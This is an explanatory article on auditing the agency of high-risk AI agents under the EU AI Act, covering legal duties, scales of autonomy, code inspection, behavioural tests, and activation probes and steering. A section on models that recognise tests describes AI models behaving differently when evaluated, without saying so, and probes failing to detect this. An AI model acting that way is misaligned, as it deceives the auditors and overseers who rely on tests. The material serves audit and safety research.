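# Agency audits and transparency duties for high-risk AI agents under the EU AI Act

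## How the EU AI Act applies to AI agents

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, sets safety requirements for systems meant for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and surgery, and places few or no requirements on other systems. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as email, browsers or databases, with limited human involvement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

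An agency audit here means examining a system's agency, and the limits claimed for it, against stated criteria and evidence. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own actions, as distinct from how capable it is. An auditor of a recruitment agent would want to know how much it does before a person must approve anything, which mailboxes and databases it can write to, and whether the claim that it never rejects a candidate on its own is true. The term does not appear in the Act, but several of the Act's duties produce material that an auditor could use. Agency audits are separate from the law of agency, which governs when one person can bind another by acting on their behalf, and from audits by public agencies.

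### The parts of an agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, describes a recruitment agent that screens CVs against the job requirements, ranks the candidates, books interviews and drafts the rejection emails. Its core is a model, usually a large language model, that takes in a description of the situation and outputs a next step. The developer or the employer writes the agent's instructions, which cover the requirements of the post, the tone of the emails and the cases to pass to a person. Tools connect the model to other software, here an applicant database, a calendar and an email account. A memory stores what has happened so far, such as which candidates have replied. Permissions limit what the agent can do with each tool, for example by letting it read applications but not delete them.

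These parts work in a loop. The software around the model supplies it with the goal, the instructions and the relevant memory. The model then outputs a request to use a tool, for example to fetch the applications for a job. If the permissions allow it, the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. This continues until the task ends or a person has to step in. Nannini and colleagues regard tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own, because an agent uses tools to send emails or change records.

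It matters to an auditor whether a limit on an agent is only an instruction to the model or is enforced outside it. The model may fail to follow an instruction never to reject a candidate, but if the email tool blocks rejections, the model cannot send one through it, whatever it outputs. Nannini and colleagues therefore want developers to restrict an agent's privileges outside the model.

### The model and the system

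The Act regulates an AI agent separately from the model it is built on. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. A model usually becomes an AI system once a developer adds an interface. Chapter V of the Act places duties on the supplier of the model, while Chapter III places duties on the supplier of a high-risk system. The two suppliers may be different companies.

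*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives reasons for addressing risks in both the model and the systems built on it. Some risks, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, are easier to address in the model, because otherwise every downstream developer would have to build the same safeguard. Other risks arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting, and the model's supplier cannot foresee all of them.

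Their opening example shows how much the setting can matter. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Models have improved since, but testing a model still cannot replace testing the agent, and results from testing the agent with one group of users may not apply to another.

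The Act's rules for models take agency into account at one point. Heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations or designated by the Commission, and a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether the Commission designates it. Suppliers of such models can follow a voluntary code of practice, which includes testing the model inside systems with tools. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code brings a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the preamble to the amending regulation states that it does not.

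### The definition of an AI system, element by element

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The recruitment agent meets all seven elements, some of them trivially.

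To count as an AI system under the Act, a system must be machine-based, which covers anything that runs on hardware and software. It must also have some autonomy. According to the Commission, only systems that depend on full manual control fail this requirement, so a program that takes a person's input and produces a recommendation by itself meets it. Both a spam filter and an agent that works unattended for hours qualify. The requirement does not distinguish between levels of autonomy, but the Commission considers the level important when a provider designs human oversight.

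Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptiveness is optional. The Commission describes it as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use. Nannini and colleagues also count accumulated memory as adaptiveness. That is debatable when the model stays fixed, but it does not affect whether an agent is an AI system.

The system must work towards explicit or implicit objectives. The Commission distinguishes these from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and documentation. The recruitment agent's objective might be to fill five interview slots with the closest matches, while its intended purpose is to help a personnel department choose staff. High-risk status depends on the intended purpose, but an agency audit would also have to examine the objectives, including any that show only in the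 agent's behaviour.

To count as an AI system under the Act, software must infer from its input how to generate outputs, which excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A script that forwards every CV containing a certain word would probably fall outside the Act, even if a vendor sold it as an "agent". An agent in which a language model selects the next step is covered.

Under the Act, an AI system's outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In the Commission's hiring example, suggesting a candidate whom a person then evaluates is a recommendation, but the same suggestion is a decision if it is applied automatically. Changing an agent's permissions can therefore change the legal category of its output, even if the model stays the same.

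Lastly, the outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. A plain chatbot also meets this element, since content is one of the listed outputs. Nannini and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that the clause captures what sets agents apart from models that only produce text.

### No separate category for agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, on its AI Act help site, the European Commission considers the definitions of AI system and general-purpose AI model enough to cover agents, without treating them as a separate category. The rules for systems and models therefore apply to agents too. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

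In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues noted that the Act did not use "agent" as a category, which they called a deliberate choice to regulate systems whatever their architecture. The Digital Omnibus has since introduced the term in a new Annex XIV, which lists the types of AI that notified bodies (independent organisations officially designated to check high-risk systems) can apply to assess. Code AIH 0401 in that annex covers emerging technologies not covered by other codes, "including Agentic AI". The annex does not define the phrase or attach duties to it. It is also somewhat unclear which code a typical agent falls under, because AIH 0301 already covers systems based on general-purpose models.

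Several agents may also count as one system. When agents supply data to a decision-making system, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat the combination as a single AI system for classification, according to *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) in WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin.

The Commission's position fits the wording of Article 3(1), but it is less clear whether the Act's duties suit agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on unstated assumptions that systems have clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and a clear division of roles. In their view, agents fit none of these assumptions well. Nannini and colleagues are more confident in the framework but still conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

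### Who answers for an agent

The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is private. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds an agent for its own use is both.

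A company that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, the original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Many sellers of general-purpose agents have an obvious reason to use this exception.

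A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on AI systems, normally supervises both provider and deployer. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since the amendment, it also has sole responsibility for supervising systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The same-group rule has exceptions, including AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. A recruitment agent from the company that developed its model would therefore come under the AI Office, while a rival agent that an independent firm built on the same model would come under a national authority. An unrelated employer using either agent would come under its national authority.

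### What the Act requires of a high-risk agent

Being an AI system does not in itself bring many duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk, from nine prohibited practices down to uses with minimal or no risk, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements at all. An agent is high-risk, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out, if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party checks under the laws in Annex I, or if its intended purpose is among the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. The provider must then meet these requirements:

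- Article 9: manage risks continuously throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria.
- Article 11: draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.
- Article 12: build the system so that it can record events automatically.
- Article 13: make the system clear enough for deployers to use properly, and supply instructions.
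- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.
- Article 15: achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it is marketed. A provider can gain a presumption of compliance by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards cited in the Union's Official Journal, but few exist. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

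### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The missing standards are one reason for the Digital Omnibus. Its preamble also cites delays in setting up national authorities. Parliament and Council signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies | Example for agents |
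|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions | Ban on harmful manipulation by an agent |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models | Duties on the supplier of an agent's model |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50 on transparency | Duties for agents that deal with people or generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | A recruitment agent |
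| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in Annex I products | An agent serving as a safety component of a medical device |

Providers of systems that generate synthetic content and were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2). A ninth prohibition, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, also took effect on 2 December.

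The amendment left Articles 9 and 12 to 15 unchanged and made limited changes to Articles 10 and 11, including simplified documentation for smaller companies. Its larger effects are on the Act's scope. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a system used solely for convenience or efficiency counts only if its failure would endanger health or safety. It also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit individual duties where product law already gives equal protection.

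High-risk systems placed on the market before the date the rules apply to them, in 2027 or 2028, are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit was lawfully placed on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale without meeting Articles 9 to 15. If its provider replaces the model or adds tools every few months, how long the exemption lasts depends on which of those changes count as significant.

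## What agency is and how it could be measured

Suppose an employer requires the recruitment agent to wait for approval before it sends an email, and later drops that step. The agent's capability is the same, because it judges CVs no better than before. Its autonomy has risen, because it now gets further without a person's input or approval, and so has its agency, since autonomy is one component of agency. The employer could also raise the agent's agency without changing the approvals, for example by letting it write to the payroll system.

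Researchers broadly agree that agency comes in degrees, but they disagree about its components. Some treat autonomy as separate from agency. An auditor's choice of components therefore affects what the audit examines.

### Ways to divide up agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

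- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its purpose were to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

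Systems can have different degrees of agency at the same task, such as a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A system that needs only the topic, and finds and compiles the papers itself, has more agency than the search engine, and the user no longer chooses the papers.

Chan and colleagues view autonomy as corresponding most closely to directness of impact. To distinguish autonomy from agency, they use the example of factory robots, which run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. They conclude that these robots are autonomous but lack agency, although "little agency" would fit better with their view that agency comes in degrees.

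*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one part of agency, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and grades each from 0 to 5. Efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment. Its grade rises with the size of the changes a system can make. It also depends on the kind of environment, with simulations counting least, settings where people carry out the system's suggestions counting more, and the physical world counting most. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to generating new goals independently. Generality ranges from performing no task to performing every human cognitive task.

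Each system has a profile of four grades. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, got 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools got 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the rest. A Waymo self-driving car got 2 for generality and 4 for the rest, so it exceeded both language models on autonomy and efficacy even though it can only drive.

Goal complexity and generality are hard to tell apart from capability. A model that can break a difficult task into parts, or work in many fields, is more capable even if no one lets it act. An auditor would want to know a system's grade on both properties, but a higher grade on either is weak evidence that the system does more on its own.

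### Levels set by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It separately defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on tools. By these definitions, an agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. The paper differs from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly in terminology, since both would have an auditor record tools and human involvement separately.

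Their five levels of autonomy depend on what is left for the user to do. The last column gives examples for an agent that handles invoices.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | An invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A clerk opens each invoice and asks the agent for the due date |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The clerk checks new suppliers while the agent matches other invoices to orders |
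| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent plans the payments and asks which suppliers to pay first |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and approves consequential actions | The agent prepares all payments and the clerk approves the large ones |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an off switch | The agent pays every invoice and the clerk reads the log |

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. An auditor needs to know more than the design, because if the clerk at level 4 approves every payment without reading it, the agent in effect works at level 5. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem of level 4.

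They also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher, and the body would run its own private tests. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one operating environment, so giving the agent a new tool could invalidate it. The process resembles an agency audit but covers only autonomy.

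Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a five-level scale for what an agent can perceive and affect. At level 1 the model works only on text that someone supplies. At level 2 it has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. Level 4 allows changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts, and level 5 allows changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They point out that approval does not make an action reversible, so a payment is just as hard to recover after a clerk has signed it off.

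### A thermostat, a chatbot and an invoice agent

Three simple cases, a thermostat, a chatbot and an invoice agent, show where these definitions work and where they are harder to apply. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) use a motion-sensitive light switch as an example of minimal agency, because it only starts one of a fixed set of responses to an outside stimulus. A plain thermostat is much the same. The chatbot is a highly capable model without tools. The invoice agent follows a short routine in which it reads an invoice, matches it to an order and pays. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 the efficacy grade shown for the chatbot. The other entries apply the published definitions, and some are debatable.

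| | Thermostat | Chatbot without tools | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | None | High, but only for text | Low |
| Directness of impact | High | Low | High |
| Goal-directedness | Holds one temperature | Depends on the request | Pays valid invoices |
| Long-term planning | None | Writes plans but cannot carry them out | Little |
| Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 3 | 2 | About 3 |
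| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Observer | Operator | Approver or observer |
| Reach of its actions (Safin and Balta) | No clear place | Level 1 | Level 5 |

The thermostat has little agency because its designer fixed every response in advance. A definition of agency based on autonomy alone would still rank it high, since it acts directly and without supervision. Its efficacy grade is also higher than the chatbot's, because even small effects on the physical world are graded 3. This case shows why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their grades as initial guidance.

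The chatbot is by far the most capable of the three, but people have to carry out whatever it suggests, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. The chatbot is still not necessarily safe, because, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes, chatbots often cause harm when users act on their outputs, for example by deploying malicious code that a model wrote.

The invoice agent may run on a small, cheap model, but it could empty an account. It doesn't fit well on the efficacy scale. The middle category covers systems that act through people, and the top category covers systems that handle physical objects, while a bank transfer involves neither. Safin and Balta's scale suits this case better because it depends on how hard an action is to undo.

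### The effect on people's agency

In AI research, "agency" can also mean how much control people keep, or feel they keep, when a machine helps them. *SoftNash* (2025) measured this feeling with the Sense of Agency Scale, a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7. People averaged 6.37 without assistance, 2.05 when conventional guidance software constrained their movements, and 5.39 with a softer form of guidance.

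These scores describe the person, so an auditor should not read them as measurements of the system. They also capture only a feeling of agency, and a recruiter who approves every ranking may feel in charge without ever changing an outcome. Chan and colleagues link the two senses of agency, arguing that people who think AI systems cannot have agency at all will not recognise when they are giving up their own.

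### Inspecting the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose reading the code that runs an agent, without running the agent itself. This is cheap, and nothing can go wrong during the test. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact:

- Actions: whether the agent can only converse, use specific tools, or run any code it writes.
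- Environment: whether it works under tight limits, inside a sealed-off container, or with access to both the internet and the computer it runs on.

The other three concern oversight:

- Orchestration: whether the developer fixed the sequence of steps, set a limit on it, or left it open-ended.
- Human in the loop: whether the agent always consults the user, consults the user only about when to stop, or never does.
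- Observability: whether users get a dashboard or explanations, only logs, or nothing.

Many of these choices appear as settings in the code. In AutoGen, the parameter for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers scored ten applications and agreed on a result for each. Eight got the highest autonomy score for actions, and seven for human involvement. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container.

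The researchers initially agreed much less about actions than about human involvement. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 overall, 0.65 on human involvement and only 0.30 on actions. The low score on actions is a problem because an auditor most needs to know what an agent can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers add their own tools or combine several frameworks, which makes the code harder to judge. Kappa may also make the disagreement look worse than it was, since it tends to be low when most items fall into one category.

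Code inspection works best for limits that the software enforces. For example, an auditor could confirm that the recruitment agent's email tool blocks rejections. It works less well for predicting how the agent will behave within those limits. A setting can also mislead, because in some AutoGen systems one agent consults the user while several others carry on without asking anyone. Cihon and colleagues recognise that counting approvals is not enough either. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and answer that it may depend on what the person is approving.

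### Testing behaviour

Feng and colleagues object that code inspection does not capture how the agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and then with closer involvement, until it passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

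This procedure makes the measure depend on capability, which it was meant to exclude. An invoice agent that pays wrong amounts without asking anyone would fail the unaided round and might be rated level 2, although nothing prevents it from paying. An auditor would also have to record what the agent does when it gets no help.

Limits in a model's capability also make its goals harder to measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the model GPT-OSS-20B followed the best route to a goal square in text-based grids. The model's accuracy fell as the grids grew larger and had more walls. A wrong move might mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, or only that it had lost track of its position.

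One of their variations avoids this problem. They first placed a key and a locked door in the grid, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. An auditor could use the same design to look for objectives that nobody gave an agent, for example by adding an irrelevant but tempting item to a recruitment task.

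### Data from real use

Once an agent is in use, its operator can measure how often people approve, correct or interrupt it, how long it works between interventions, and how many of its actions someone later reverses. These figures cover situations that testers didn't anticipate. They can also show where practice differs from design, such as an approval step where the clerk never refuses anything.

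A fall in interruptions may mean that the agent has improved or that its users have stopped checking. Rare failures may not appear for months, and by then the harm has already happened. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, as Anthropic's office shop showed. The provider or the employer may also be the only one with the data.

### Reading the model's activations

Behaviour is indirect evidence, so some researchers look inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some property from these activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues recorded a model's activations for true and false statements and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The early to middle layers held enough information to separate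 them. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when its activations distinguish the true statement from the false one.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) gives the formula for a probe that measures traits such as risk-seeking:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training sets w and b so that risk-seeking examples score high and risk-averse ones score low. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and adding a multiple of that direction to h, which is called steering, may change what the model does.

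### The proposal by Boddy and Joseph

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure and control agency in this way. They argue that existing benchmarks for agents mix agency with intelligence, because they mainly reward the completion of tasks. In their view agency has at least three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps its preferences and decision patterns across tasks, whatever the current task requires.
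- Independent operation: how far it proceeds by making reasonable assumptions, without repeatedly asking for clarification.
- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, by changing its approach when the first one fails.

A recruitment agent with high preference rigidity might favour a certain style of CV for every post. One with high independent operation would guess what an unclear job requirement meant instead of asking. One with high goal persistence would look for another way to contact a candidate after an email bounced.

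Each dimension would have an "agency slider". The idea comes from Chen and colleagues, who in 2024 used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. For agency, the method would work as follows:

1. Researchers train two probes for each dimension. The control probe, trained on multi-step scenarios, supplies a direction v. The reader probe supplies a score.
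2. They choose the layers at which steering has the largest effect on tasks kept out of the training.
3. The operator sets a target between −1 and 1 for the dimension.
4. While the agent runs, software adds a multiple of the direction to the activations: h ← h + αv. A controller adjusts α to bring the reader's score to the target.

Boddy and Joseph scale α so that an α of 1 raises the reader's raw output by one standard deviation, measured over a fixed set of calibration scenarios. If the outputs on those scenarios have a standard deviation of 4, an α of 1 raises the output by 4 and an α of −0.5 lowers it by 2.

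A standard deviation depends on the model and the scenarios, so the expectation that the sliders will have the same meaning across models and deployments is doubtful. One standard deviation is a small change in behaviour for a model that behaves much the same in every scenario, but it could be a large change for a more variable model. Two agents with identical settings might therefore act quite differently.

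The controller changes α until the reader shows the desired score, so the score is no longer independent evidence that the agent's behaviour has changed. An auditor would have to check the behaviour separately. The auditor would also need to look at the agent's tools and permissions, which none of the three dimensions covers.

Boddy and Joseph report no trained probes or test results for their proposed approach, and they acknowledge that it needs empirical validation. The regulatory uses they suggest, such as limits on agency in particular industries, depend on a measurement that nobody had shown to work when they proposed it.

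### Later experiments

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, ran an experiment close to what they had in mind. Yap trained probes for five traits of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model: autonomy, tool-use eagerness, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The training examples were pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it. Yap then steered the model's behavior as it worked on 50 agent tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user questions.

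Steering increased the model's autonomy. Without it, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. With an α of 2, the average number of questions per task fell from 1.04 to 0.12, and the number of other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The range of α that worked was narrow, and at an α of 5 the model stopped using tools altogether.

Persistence could not be controlled in this way. Its probe was the least accurate of the five. At an α of 2, steering towards persistence made the agent take fewer turns and made it much less likely to ask the user. All five directions mainly changed whether the model acted or asked. Yap concludes that the model has one dominant "agency axis", but two of the five behavioural measures were opposites by construction, because both depended on questions to the user.

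An accurate probe may also be useless for control. The probes for risk calibration and tool-use eagerness were almost equally accurate, each explaining about 79% of the variation in its labels. Steering along the tool-use direction made the agent use more tools, but steering along the risk direction only suppressed activity. The risk direction correlated with whether prompts were risky or cautious, but changing the activations along it did not make the agent bolder or more careful.

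Goals may be harder to find than autonomy. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. This matters for agency sliders because they rely on linear directions. Still, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded from the model, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal were probably errors about the grid. But changing the activations at a single layer did not alter the agent's moves, so the researchers could not show that the model relied on these maps.

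Boddy and Joseph propose three dimensions of agency, which are independent operation, goal persistence and preference rigidity. Independent operation has some experimental support, from one model on 50 tasks, but goal persistence failed in the same experiment. Neither Yap nor Arghal and colleagues tested preference rigidity.

### Models that recognise tests

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The usual check is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this is unreliable because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests, and its successor Opus 4.6 identified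 45.5%. Yet unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3% of cases.

A model may therefore recognise a test without writing anything about it. To find out whether researchers could detect this from activations, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer when it judged a prompt to be a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried ten linear probes and two other families of methods, but none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

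In the experiment, when a system prompt reminded the model of its training, the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, but in almost none of its answers to two sets of agent tasks. The methods were therefore tested mostly on detecting when the model recognized obvious exam questions, which should be the easier case. It is still unknown how well they would work on realistic agent tests.

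It is also unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Some of the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review found clear effects on safety-related behaviour, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing test results with records of real use. Steering might also help. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, then used steering to make it act more as it would in ordinary use. The best protection is probably a limit enforced outside the model, because it holds whether or not the model recognises a test.

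### Probes that follow the wording

A probe may respond to the wording or layout of its training examples instead of the property it is meant to measure. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on probes meant to detect whether a model is under evaluation. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It missed every test prompt written in a conversational style.

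To fix this, Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted the answer. The error on rewritten chat messages fell to 7.2%, and the new probe recognised all the conversational test prompts. But those tests used the same four datasets as the training examples. When she applied the new probe to 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, it classified every one as ordinary use. It may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than the purpose of the prompts.

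Probes for agency face the same risk. If every example of independent behaviour contains a phrase like "use your own judgement", and every contrasting example contains "check with me first", a probe can score perfectly just by detecting those phrases. An auditor would want to see the probe work on new tasks with different wording. Steering experiments such as Yap's also test whether the probe's direction affects what the agent does.

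### One score or several

A single agency score can hide large differences between systems, although it would be easy to compare across products and to use in a rule. On the scales of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a simple invoice agent might get 4 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. The total is 10, the same as for ChatGPT-3.5, which cannot make payments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add up their grades, and Chai and Railton also prefer a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy.

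A single score could miss differences in what agents do, even though Yap found a single axis, with steering for one trait moving the others as well. After steering for autonomy, 48% of tool calls ran code, up from none. After steering for tool-use eagerness, 88% were web searches. Both agents acted more and asked less, but running code can do more damage than searching the web.

The components also affect each other. Safin and Balta consider it viable to let an agent scan new legislation and post briefings unattended, because the agent cannot alter official records. The same autonomy would be much riskier in an agent that makes payments, because nobody would catch a mistake before the payment went through. A rule that needs thresholds could set one for each component or for risky combinations.

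### Questions for an agency audit

Each way of measuring agency covers something that the others miss, so an audit would need to combine them. It would ask:

- What goal does the agent pursue, and how much of the method does it choose for itself?
- What can it read, change, send or spend, and which of those actions are hard to undo?
- At which steps must a person act, and does the software enforce this or does the model only have an instruction?
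- Does the person at each of those steps ever refuse or correct anything?
- When something blocks the agent, does it stop, ask, or look for a way around?
- Does it pursue anything that nobody asked it to pursue?
- Does it behave in real use as it did in tests, and could it have recognised the tests?
- If the provider relies on a probe, does the probe still work when the wording changes, and does steering along its direction change the agent's behaviour?
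- Which model, tools, permissions and workplace do the results cover?

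## When an AI agent counts as high-risk

Article 6 of the Act gives two routes by which an AI system becomes high-risk, and neither depends directly on how much the system does on its own. The provider classifies its own agent before marketing it, by answering four questions:

1. Is the agent a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and does the product need a third-party conformity assessment? If so, the agent is high-risk under Article 6(1).
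2. Does the agent's intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If so, it is normally high-risk under Article 6(2).
3. Does an agent with an Annex III use perform only a minor task of a kind that Article 6(3) exempts? If so, it is not high-risk under Annex III.
4. Does that agent profile people? If so, the exemption is not available.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions on 19 May 2026. Its web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, invited comments until 23 July and still presented the text as a draft in early September. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. The final guidelines will not be binding. The draft predates the adoption of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, so the amended Act prevails wherever it differs from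 the draft.

### Products and safety components

Article 6(1) covers agents in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that stops an infusion pump when it detects a likely overdose is a safety component, because its purpose is to protect patients. Another agent in the same pump that writes usage reports for the hospital's purchasing department is not a safety component.

The preamble to the EU's amending regulation defines a safety function as preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of people or property. The provider determines whether a system has that purpose. An agent does not become a safety component merely because it runs inside a regulated product.

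High-risk status under Article 6(1) does not guarantee that an outside body will examine the agent. Some product laws let the manufacturer choose between assessment by a notified body and a procedure based on harmonised standards. The preamble confirms that the manufacturer keeps this choice when the product contains a high-risk AI system.

### The uses in Annex III

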